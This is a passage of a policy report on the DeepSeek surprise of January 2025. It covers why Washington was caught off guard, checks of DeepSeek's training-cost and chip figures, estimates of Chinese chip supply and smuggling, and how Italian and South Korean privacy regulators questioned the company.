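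Some American military personnel began downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code to their workstations in autumn 2024, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025). The downloads did not worry the Pentagon's security teams at the time, according to a repost of the same report, *Pentagon Employees Connected To Chinese DeepSeek Servers For Days Before Block* (2025).

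*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, says Pentagon employees used DeepSeek's chatbot in autumn 2024 and takes this as a sign that some national security staff knew what DeepSeek could do. That may read too much into the episode. Bloomberg described downloads of code, which might have been the work of a few programmers looking for a free tool, and nothing in its report suggests that they assessed the model or told a superior about it. Still, the Pentagon had DeepSeek's code on its computers months before senior officials were asking what DeepSeek was.

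Brian Chau, who was writing about AI policy in Washington, did not hear anyone there mention DeepSeek in 2024. In his newsletter, From the New World, he estimated that common knowledge among academics and industry takes around two years to reach the capital. He is generalising from his own conversations, and he uses the episode to argue that Washington should fund more experimental AI research. But his recollection fits what others reported.

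### Who said they were surprised

Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to The Cipher Brief's column. R1 came out on the day Trump replaced Biden, which makes it harder to judge either administration. Biden's officials had been in office for every earlier release in the table but left hours after R1 was released, and Trump's had been in office for a week when Nvidia's shares fell.

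Many American companies were no better prepared. Columbia Journalism Review reported that technology firms had not expected China to be a serious competitor in AI, and that much of the press covered the news as a contest between the United States and China. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's release AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957.

In Europe, the first reactions that Mok describes came from data protection authorities. The Italian regulator opened an investigation, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores a day later. Ireland's regulator also began to act. Both regulators were asking about users' personal data, so their actions don't show whether either government had expected a Chinese model of this quality. Nor does a later warning by the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service show whether Estonia had expected one. It said that DeepSeek's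 spread "provides a channel for promoting Chinese propaganda in the West", as quoted in Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026).

Allied governments could have read DeepSeek's papers as early as the Americans could. If they relied on Washington's view of China's progress instead, they would have repeated its mistake about the size of the American lead.

### OpenAI's estimate of four to six months

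Goodrich says the Americans had thought they were two years ahead of their Chinese rivals, and Chau remembers the same figure as conventional wisdom in Washington. But at least a few officials had apparently heard a much smaller estimate.

Katrina Mulligan, who worked on building closer ties between OpenAI and the military and intelligence agencies, told a conference in June 2025 that her team had spoken to senior US officials before the company released its first reasoning model. They included officials at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy. OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. The Washington Times (2025), which reported her remarks, added that DeepSeek became widely known five months later.

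The dates are roughly consistent with her account. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) after o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024. The briefing took place before o1-preview's release, so the gap between the briefing and R1 was somewhat longer and could easily have been five months.

Measuring between other releases gives shorter lags. R1-Lite-Preview appeared 69 days, or about 2.3 months, after o1-preview. DeepSeek compared R1 with the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December, 46 days before R1. On either measure, OpenAI had overestimated its lead. But OpenAI must have finished o1-preview some time before releasing it, and counting from then would lengthen the lag. Four to six months was a good estimate, but it was too imprecise for the match with R1 to prove much.

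Mulligan was describing a private conversation most of a year later, and was speaking for OpenAI, which had an interest in how officials saw it. Ten days after R1's release, OpenAI held an event near Capitol Hill to persuade officials and legislators that it deserved Washington's full support. *Sam Altman's changing pitch to Washington* (2025) called the DeepSeek news a "sharp rebuke" to the company's claim to lead the world. An account in which OpenAI had correctly warned the government about its rivals suits the company, though Mulligan also admitted that OpenAI had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese.

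That admission also explains how officials could have heard the estimate and still been surprised. OpenAI was describing its lead over all its competitors. An official who assumed that the nearest competitor was Google or Anthropic could have accepted that they were four to six months behind and still believed that China was two years behind. Mulligan does not report anyone in the room saying how far behind the best Chinese laboratory was.

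The new administration soon gave nearly the same estimate. On 28 January David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News (*China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*) that R1 was comparable to an OpenAI model from about four months earlier and that the American lead was three to six months. If Mulligan is right, people in the previous administration had received a very similar estimate before the shock. Washington might have lost some of that knowledge in the change of government, though there is no public record of what the departing officials passed on.

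### Lag, price, openness or obscurity

The four-month lag should not have surprised anyone who believed OpenAI's estimate and applied it to China, but it was a large surprise to anyone who expected a two-year lag. The difference matters to governments because a two-year lead gives them time to write rules or prepare cyber defences after an American model has shown what is possible, while four months leaves little time for either.

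Investors seem to have cared more about the price. R1 cost users about 90% less than o1 for similar quality, by Mok's estimate, and the $5.6 million figure suggested that a rival might not need vast numbers of Nvidia's chips. If so, the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies planned to spend on data centres looked excessive. The technical report had stated in December that the $5.6 million covered a single training run and left out earlier research, but many people who saw the number in January headlines did not know this.

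R1's open weights made it much harder for Washington to restrict access to the model, as Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution pointed out in GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat*. But openness cannot explain why R1 came as a surprise, since V2 and V3 were open-weight too. It should have made the surprise less likely, because anyone who doubted DeepSeek's scores could have checked them.

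DeepSeek's obscurity explains more of the surprise. A government that expected a Chinese breakthrough would probably have looked first at Alibaba, Tencent or a state-backed laboratory. Goodrich calls DeepSeek an outlier with no strong connection to the Chinese government. Its researchers also had fewer foreign ties than many Americans might have assumed. Zegart and a research assistant found detailed information on 201 of the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never trained outside China, and most of the 49 who had spent time in the United States had stayed for only a year. American professors and employers would therefore have had few former students or colleagues there to tell them about the company. But the papers naming the researchers were public, and Zegart's team found most of what it needed on the open internet.

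### Was it an intelligence failure?

Zegart says that DeepSeek surprised the CIA but gives no source. Chip Usher of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, was more cautious in The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek breakthrough and what it means for national security*. He said he would "hazard a guess" that American intelligence had not identified DeepSeek as close to a breakthrough. He based this on the reactions of investors and policymakers, and acknowledged that he had not seen the current reporting.

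What the agencies knew is classified, so a failure of collection is unproven. Policymakers' surprise is weak evidence for one, because an agency might have reported on DeepSeek to people who did not read the report or thought it unimportant. New ministers and advisers might not yet have seen it. Secret collection could have revealed things that DeepSeek did not publish, such as R1's scores before its release or the number of chips the company owned. If the agencies lacked that information, part of the surprise was of the first kind, in which a government doesn't have the information. But public information was enough to learn that DeepSeek existed, that its models were cheap and good, and that it had a working reasoning model by November.

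The better-supported explanation is that this public evidence did not reach decision-makers. Academics, engineers, two financial news services and some Pentagon staff had pieces of it, but Chau heard nothing about it in Washington policy circles. This is the second kind of surprise. The obvious objection is that this explanation relies on hindsight. China had many AI companies in 2024, most of them claimed impressive scores, and people would soon have stopped listening to an official who raised the alarm about each one.

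The Cipher Brief's column suggests that analysts could have started from local industrial policy. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards computing costs, so analysts following such schemes would have known to watch companies there. This is not very convincing, because Hangzhou is also home to Alibaba and many other technology companies, and a subsidy open to all of them would not have pointed to DeepSeek. The column's other clues, including glowing profiles in the Chinese press and a 1,950-square-metre office, would have fitted plenty of startups that failed. DeepSeek's releases were a better signal. In November it was one of very few companies anywhere that could show a reasoning model close to OpenAI's.

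Many officials also had a reason to discount such signals. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which made it easy to assume that China would stay behind. "The assumption was that U.S. AI was far ahead," said Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in the council's *President's Inbox Recap*. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, told The Cipher Brief that many people in the national security community still saw China simply as a thief of other countries' technology. Anyone who held either belief might have dismissed DeepSeek's scores as exaggerated or copied. That would be the third kind of surprise, in which people receive the information but misjudge it.

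A public conversation from the end of the Biden administration gives some idea of what officials were paying attention to. On 9 December 2024, 19 days after R1-Lite-Preview came out, the White House special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, spoke at length about AI and China at a Washington think tank (transcript in CSIS's *International AI Policy*, 2024). He discussed the 2022 chip controls, new restrictions on memory chips, smuggling, and the electricity that American data centres would need. Neither he nor his interviewer mentioned DeepSeek or compared any Chinese model with an American one.

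The two men talked about the chips that China could buy and its military's use of them, but never about the AI models that Chinese companies had already built. This doesn't prove that Buchanan had never heard of DeepSeek, since he was there to talk about policy and some of what he knew would have been secret. He wasn't complacent about the controls either, and agreed that poor enforcement would threaten their whole logic.

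Confidence in the controls was also premature. DeepSeek had acquired many of its chips before the rules tightened, and Goodrich points out that no government can control what it has already let out. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15%, and that they might need another year or two to have their full effect. A strong Chinese model in early 2025 was therefore compatible with controls that worked slowly. Washington nevertheless split, according to Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, into "downplayers", who suspected a hidden supply of chips and still trusted the controls, and "hypers", who thought the controls had failed. Doshi himself thought it too early to weaken them. His comments appear with those of several colleagues in *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025).

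Others thought the mistake was the market's reaction. Goodrich called the panic mostly a misunderstanding, because DeepSeek had a lot of computing power and would need more chips to improve its models. Microsoft and Meta left their spending plans unchanged. On this view, officials had made too little of the information they had, and investors made too much of it by treating a predictable advance as proof that chips no longer mattered. The 4.3-month lag supports the claim that R1 was roughly on trend. But selling too many Nvidia shares on one Monday in January was a separate error, and it doesn't explain why people hadn't heard of DeepSeek the previous autumn.

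The second kind of surprise has the most evidence behind it, and the third helps explain why the information travelled so slowly. An official who believes China is two years behind has little reason to ask for a briefing on a startup in Hangzhou, and his staff have little reason to offer one.

### What people wanted to change

Members of Congress focused first on devices and chips, making two requests that would not have helped Washington notice the next comparable Chinese advance sooner. Four senators wrote to the Pentagon on 10 February to ask how many employees had connected to DeepSeek's servers, according to Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Leads Bipartisan Inquiry Into Chinese DeepSeek on Pentagon Devices* (2025). The leaders of the House committee on China urged the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to review further controls on chips that DeepSeek relied on, according to Internet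 Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025). A lobbyist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* saw "no signs of easing up" in politicians' statements about export controls.

Former intelligence officials and think tanks had proposals that might help. Usher wanted more "techno-economic intelligence", which means collecting and analysing information on the foreign companies and technologies that affect economic competition. The Cipher Brief's column set out a detailed plan for this, which would turn a small office under the Director of National Intelligence into a centre with the authority to plan collection and deal with companies. Under the plan, the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments, would report every year to Congress and the public on the most important technologies, drawing on companies in the United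 States and allied countries. The CIA, the National Security Agency and the Treasury and Commerce departments would put more resources into Chinese technology.

The column also proposed making it easier for analysts to talk to American companies. Under the rules it describes, an analyst had to go through a burdensome bureaucratic process before contacting someone in industry, because the agencies treated this as collecting foreign intelligence. Of all the proposals, this one addresses the DeepSeek case most directly, because engineers at American AI companies knew about DeepSeek and a phone call might have been enough. Such rules have good reasons behind them, since intelligence agencies that can question domestic companies freely may learn more about citizens than the law intends. Companies also have an interest in disparaging rivals and defending their budgets, as the OpenAI briefing shows,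 so an analyst would need to ask more than one.

Senators on the intelligence committee had made similar demands as early as April 2021, when they pressed the agencies to pay more attention to China's technological advances, according to Roll Call's *Senators press spy agencies to focus on China's technological advances* (2021). Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the committee in 2021, was still asking in December 2025. Newsio's *‘Terrifying’* (2025) reported him saying that the United States had seriously expanded its spying on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology only in the previous two to three years, and that the agencies still concentrated too much on foreign governments and militaries. If he has the dates right, the expansion began one to two years before R1 and did not prevent the surprise, and more collection may not help much when the missing information is already on a public website.

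Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the agencies have changed since then, because their collection priorities are secret. The most visible change is CAISI's testing of Chinese models, which gives Congress and allied governments some of the public assessment the reformers wanted, but covers only models that have already been released. Warner's complaint, ten months after the shock, suggests that he, at least, thought the intelligence agencies still had work to do.

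Warner also worried about the allies. He said that Britain, the Netherlands and France had publicly expressed reluctance to share intelligence with the United States because they feared that Washington was politicising it. An ally that shares less may also receive less, and it would then need its own people to follow Chinese developers' papers and try out their models. The British, Dutch and French governments could have been doing this since DeepSeek's first releases.

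## DeepSeek's chips and training costs

The cost figure that alarmed investors in January 2025 came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which also gave enough detail for outsiders to check part of the figure. DeepSeek multiplied the GPU-hours it had used (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) by $2, its assumed hourly price for renting a chip. It used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls.

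| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

According to DeepSeek's report, this total leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to see whether it helps, and a developer may run many of these before the final training run. The total also leaves out salaries. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared quoting the headline figure to treating one line of a product's bill of materials as its whole cost. They noted that a team had spent several months developing one of DeepSeek's main innovations,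 which reduces the memory a model needs while it answers.

Even the dollar value of the final run depends on the assumed price per GPU-hour, so the number of hours is the better figure to check. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model of V3's design should need about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is close to DeepSeek's figure. But it put the cost at $2.9 million because it assumed a much lower price per hour than DeepSeek did.

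### Do the hours add up?

Pre-training took 96% of the hours. In this stage a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, which for V3 was 14.8 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, each parameter in use requires about six operations per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to improve it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, so about 37 billion are in use at a time. The training compute was therefore roughly:

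6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 2.664 million GPU-hours come to about 9.6 billion seconds, and dividing the operations by that gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip. The H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴, and Patel and colleagues say the H800 has the same computing power. On DeepSeek's figures, its chips ran at about 35% of their peak speed.

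That is an ordinary result for a large training run, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Willison noted in *DeepSeek v3* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on about 15 trillion tokens, 11 times as many hours as V3. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, which is also about 11 times as many as V3 uses. The same calculation puts Meta's chips at about 33% of their peak. V3's use of fewer parameters per token therefore explains nearly all of the saving, and there is no need to assume hidden chips or an extraordinary gain in efficiency.

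The 35% figure is slightly less impressive because DeepSeek did part of the training with 8-bit numbers, which these chips can process twice as fast. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* explains that the real gain was less than double because some of the work still needed more precise numbers.

### Why this does not prove the claim

A check like this can expose an impossible claim. With every chip running at its full 16-bit speed, pre-training would have taken about 920,000 GPU-hours, so a company that reported 500,000 would have had to explain the figure. But people suspected DeepSeek of reporting too few hours, and the check is unlikely to catch a moderate understatement. If pre-training had taken twice as long as reported, the chips would have run at about 17% of their peak speed, which is poor but quite possible.

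The calculation also relies on DeepSeek's own figures for training tokens and GPU-hours, which, unlike V3's parameter count, can't be checked against the published weights. If DeepSeek had halved both figures in its report, the result would still have been 35%. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* reconstructed the GPU-hours from DeepSeek's statement that a cluster of 2,048 H800s took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens. This gives the same 2.66 million GPU-hours and implies that pre-training lasted about 55 days. The match shows that the report is internally consistent, but carefully invented figures would be too.

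The calculation also doesn't identify the chips, because an H800 calculates as fast as an H100 and the figures would be the same if DeepSeek had secretly used H100s. The two chips differ mainly in how quickly they exchange data. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper by DeepSeek, the link between H800s in the same machine carries 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. The paper describes how DeepSeek worked around this, for example by avoiding a common method of splitting the work that needs a lot of traffic between chips. A company with plenty of H100s would have had much less reason to do this. This is decent circumstantial evidence that DeepSeek designed V3 for H800s, though it doesn't rule out H100s elsewhere in the company. Outsiders might have learned more from the training code, but DeepSeek did not release it, as the Jamestown Foundation's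 *DeepSeek’s Background Raises Multiple Concerns* notes.

An allied ministry could have done this arithmetic on 26 December 2024, the day the report came out. It would have learned that a competent Chinese company could plausibly train a model of this quality in two months with about 2,000 chips, but not how many other chips DeepSeek had.

### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek's original paper on R1, its reasoning model, did not report how much computing power was used in training. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek left the figure out deliberately, because it would have shown that the company had more chips than its story suggested. DeepSeek supplied a figure on 17 September 2025, 240 days after releasing the model, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The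 training cost is in the supplement.

An updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the same breakdown. DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by trial and error, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating example answers took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Some headlines gave this figure as the cost of the model, including CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, so the $294,000 was in addition to roughly $6 million already spent, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Together the two models took about 2.9 million GPU-hours, of which the reasoning stage accounted for only 5%. The $294,000 also excludes tests on a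 smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

If the figure is right, Patel and colleagues were probably wrong about why DeepSeek had kept quiet, since disclosing that it used 512 chips for less than 12 days would not have revealed a large hidden stock. But the figure comes from DeepSeek itself, and a journal's reviewers can ask for missing details but don't inspect data centres. The breakdown also doesn't mention any failed attempts.

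### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek's total stock of chips determines how many experiments the company can run and how large its next model can be. Patel and colleagues published the most influential estimate on 31 January 2025. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. They referred readers to SemiAnalysis's own Accelerator Model for the detail behind these totals, so outsiders cannot easily check the figures.

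The $1.6 billion is an estimate of the cost of all DeepSeek's servers, while the $5.576 million in the V3 report is the price of using 2,048 chips, about 4% of the estimated stock, for two months. The two figures are therefore compatible, even though the first is nearly 290 times the second. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, which uses some of them for trading. The size of the stock still matters, because if DeepSeek could run 10,000 H800s together as efficiently as it ran 2,048, it could repeat all of V3's training in 12 days.

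On 16 April 2025 the US House Select Committee on the CCP announced that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used over 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been obtained" by getting around export controls (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). The committee took the number from SemiAnalysis, as Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* noted. It is higher than the earlier estimate because it includes 10,000 A100s. SemiAnalysis had written that DeepSeek could use the chips in its count for several purposes, but the committee described them as the chips DeepSeek had developed its model on.

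Sorting the chips listed in the committee's report by when Nvidia could sell them to China also gives a different impression from the headline.

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, when High-Flyer bought them in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, for nearly seven months in 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, at the time of the estimate |
| H100 | 10,000 | No, not without a licence since 2022 |

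The seven-month figure comes from *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, are of a type that would have had to be licensed or smuggled. An H20 does 16-bit calculations at only about 15% of an H100's speed, though it is good at running finished models. For training, the 50,000 Hopper chips would therefore be equivalent to about 25,000 H100s.

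### The official's claims and the replies

In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s. The official said the company had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls, and was trying to access American chips remotely through data centres there. NDTV carried the Reuters report under the headline *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, although the official had declined to say whether the evasion succeeded.

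Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek did have H100s and had acquired them after the ban. They said it had far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of another AI company claimed in January, but Reuters could not verify the number. "Far fewer" could mean SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000, or a few hundred.

The official also said that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services, and would probably continue to do so. The official cited more than 150 references to the company in procurement records of the Chinese armed forces and related organisations, which Reuters could not independently verify either. Even genuine references are hard to interpret, because a military hospital can download DeepSeek's model and hire somebody else to install it. The official said the support went well beyond this and included technology services for military research institutes,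 but did not produce evidence of contracts or payments, which would settle the question.

DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its chips or the shell companies. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it has said elsewhere that it did not train its models on illegally imported chips. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had "used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Nvidia was describing the chips DeepSeek had used, while the official and Reuters' other sources were describing the chips it had. These accounts may not conflict, since a company can train a model on H800s while keeping H100s for other work. Nvidia also had a strong interest in the answer because its sales to China were in dispute.

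Singapore supplied the closest thing to hard evidence of smuggling. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The committee's report described these as charges for illegally exporting chips to DeepSeek, which goes further than Reuters did. The fraud charges don't establish that DeepSeek received the servers, though a trial might reveal where they went.

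### What later evidence confirmed

There is no longer serious doubt that DeepSeek has H800s. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed delivering them before the restrictions took effect. DeepSeek has also acknowledged having A100s, the first item on SemiAnalysis's list, but this does not support the number SemiAnalysis gives. The claim that DeepSeek has H100s still rests on anonymous testimony.

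The committee later obtained some of Nvidia's internal records. In January 2026 its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the commerce secretary that Nvidia's staff had given DeepSeek extensive technical help in making its training more efficient. His letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) quotes an internal Nvidia report's statement that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same sentence appears word for word in the summary of DeepSeek's own technical report, so Nvidia's staff had probably copied it rather than confirmed the figure themselves.

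The records show that Nvidia knew more than the public about how DeepSeek worked. A committee of Congress could demand them because Nvidia is an American company, but an allied parliament would have had to request them or wait for the committee's letter.

The most serious allegation about DeepSeek's later models came in December 2025, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with banned Nvidia chips from the Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper. According to the report, suppliers installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them. After the server makers' inspectors had checked the sites, the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China. The Information cited unnamed sources, and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) repeated the claims without confirming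 them. Bloomberg did not name the model or the countries, but the model was probably V4, DeepSeek's next generation.

If the story is true, the V3 calculation would be a poor guide to V4. Blackwell chips are much faster than the H800s used for V3, so a count of GPU-hours would be hard to interpret unless DeepSeek also said which chips it had used. A company that had used smuggled chips would have a strong reason not to disclose this. DeepSeek could be open about V3 more easily because it had bought its H800s legally.

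### Counting Huawei's chips

Export controls apply to all of China, not just DeepSeek. A national count of AI chips normally starts with Huawei, the country's leading designer of them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. He expected most or all of them to go to Chinese customers.

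In September 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company intended to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That would put 2025 output of this chip alone at around 300,000, which is 50% more than Kessler's maximum for the whole range. The 2026 figure was also a plan rather than actual output. Kessler had an interest in a low number because he was defending controls he administered, and Huawei had an interest in a high one because it wanted customers to believe it could deliver.

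Huawei's chip output is hard to estimate partly because the share of chips that work is uncertain. Huawei relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which prints many copies of a chip (dies) on each silicon wafer. Research for CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* found that in early 2025 each wafer held about 80 dies of Huawei's AI chip, of which about 16, or 20%, worked fully. An unknown share of the rest worked less well. If SMIC raised the share of fully working dies to 40%, it would double their output without extra machines or wafers, and an analyst counting machines from outside would miss the increase. The 20% figure came from a single source and is now old.

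According to IFP, Huawei also used shell companies to buy more than two million dies, in violation of American controls, from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The US government learned of this only after Huawei had the dies. Since a 910C combines two dies, this stock would be enough for about a million chips before any losses in assembly, or five years of production at Kessler's maximum. An accurate estimate of SMIC's output could therefore lead to a badly wrong estimate of Huawei's deliveries. The TSMC dies may explain some of the difference between Kessler's figure and Bloomberg's, though Bloomberg's sources may also have been optimistic. A count of Huawei's chips leaves out other Chinese designs, including the chips Alibaba says it is using to train the next Qwen.

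### Smuggled and rented chips

Figures for Chinese chip production exclude smuggled chips, and official trade figures usually attribute them to another country. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in June 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to support a precise policy. The middle estimate is more than two-thirds of the number Kessler said Huawei could make in 2025, and many of the smuggled Nvidia chips would be better than Huawei's.

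Nvidia's sales records alone can't be used to trace its chips. The House committee found it suspicious that a large share of Nvidia's revenue came from Singapore while less than 2% of shipments went there. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia answered that the revenue figures show customers' billing addresses, often those of subsidiaries of American companies, and that the goods went to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not to China. That reasonably explains most of the difference, but knowing where a chip was first delivered would not tell Nvidia whether it was later shipped elsewhere. If The Information's account is accurate, even an inspector who had seen the servers running in a third country would have been wrong about where they ended up.

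Rented chips are even harder to trace because they never enter China. In June 2025 a Chinese company could legally use restricted Nvidia chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, unless the US had blacklisted the company or the exporter knew that the company was helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. The chips belong to the data centre's operator, and the export records correctly list Malaysia as their destination. Only the operator's customer records, or perhaps its network traffic, would show that a Chinese developer was training a model there. The US has since tightened its rules on remote access. A rule on Nvidia's H200 chips, in place by January 2026, bars licence holders from giving prohibited users, such as the Chinese military, remote access to them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. To enforce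 these rules, the US will need information from operators abroad, who may know only the name of the local firm that signed the contract.

Some allied governments could know more about this than the US government. A government with large data centres on its territory can ask the operators who is renting thousands of chips for weeks at a time, and for what. A training run the size of V3's, which used 2,048 chips for eight weeks, would be large enough for an operator to notice. In June 2025 Malaysia, which is not an American ally, was investigating whether a Chinese company had used Nvidia servers in the country to train language models.

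## What allied authorities learned by questioning and testing DeepSeek

Privacy regulators in allied countries also questioned DeepSeek directly, within two weeks of R1's release. Italy and South Korea wrote to the company three days apart, but only South Korea got useful answers.

### Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing on 28 January 2025 and gave them 20 days to reply. It published its questions in *IA* (Garante privacy, 2025). It asked which personal data DeepSeek collected, from where, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether the data was kept on servers in China. It also asked what information DeepSeek had used to train its AI, which developers rarely disclose much about, and how it informed people if it had taken their data from websites.

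DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), did not apply to it. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the authority concluded that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy and ordered it to stop processing their data immediately. In a press release that day, it called the reply wholly insufficient and said it had opened an investigation.

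The Garante found breaches of seven articles of the GDPR. Among other things, DeepSeek had failed to cooperate, had no representative in the EU and offered its privacy policy only in English. But the Garante took most of its facts, including that DeepSeek stored data in China, from that policy, which anyone could have read online. DeepSeek's reply added a legal argument but no information about training data.

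### South Korea

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's privacy regulator, emailed DeepSeek on 31 January to ask how the company collected and processed personal data, on what legal basis, and whether it sent any abroad. The commission began its own analysis of the service without waiting for a reply, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. On 10 February DeepSeek appointed the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee as its local agent. The company admitted that it had partly neglected Korean law when it launched worldwide, and promised to cooperate.

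Five days later, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on the commission's recommendation. The commission said it had avoided a full ban because this "could be controversial before its liability is officially determined", according to The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*. The commission had already found that user information was going to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, but could not yet say what the information was.

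By 24 April, DeepSeek had handed over documents on its overseas transfers, and the commission reported that the company had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling them or getting their consent. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that one recipient, the ByteDance affiliate Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, had received the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it needed the transfers for security and to improve the user interface. The commission replied that neither purpose required whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

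During the inspection, DeepSeek also let users keep their prompts out of training, added age checks and fixed several security flaws. The commission recommended that it delete the prompts it had already transferred. Under Korean law, such a recommendation becomes binding if the company accepts it within ten days. DeepSeek accepted in four days, although Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

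| | Italy | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator writes to DeepSeek | 28 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 |
| DeepSeek's response | 29 January: says EU privacy law does not apply | 10 February: names a local agent and promises to cooperate |
| Restriction | 30 January: order to stop processing Italian users' data | 15 February: DeepSeek suspends new downloads |
| What still worked that day | The website, for existing users | The website and apps already installed |
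| New facts about DeepSeek | Almost none | Who received user data, and what it included |
| Situation in January 2026 | Order still in force | Downloads available since 28 April 2025 |

The Korean findings came 83 days after the first letter and concern only data handling. They don't show what Volcano Engine did with the prompts or whether any Chinese agency saw them.

### Why the results differed

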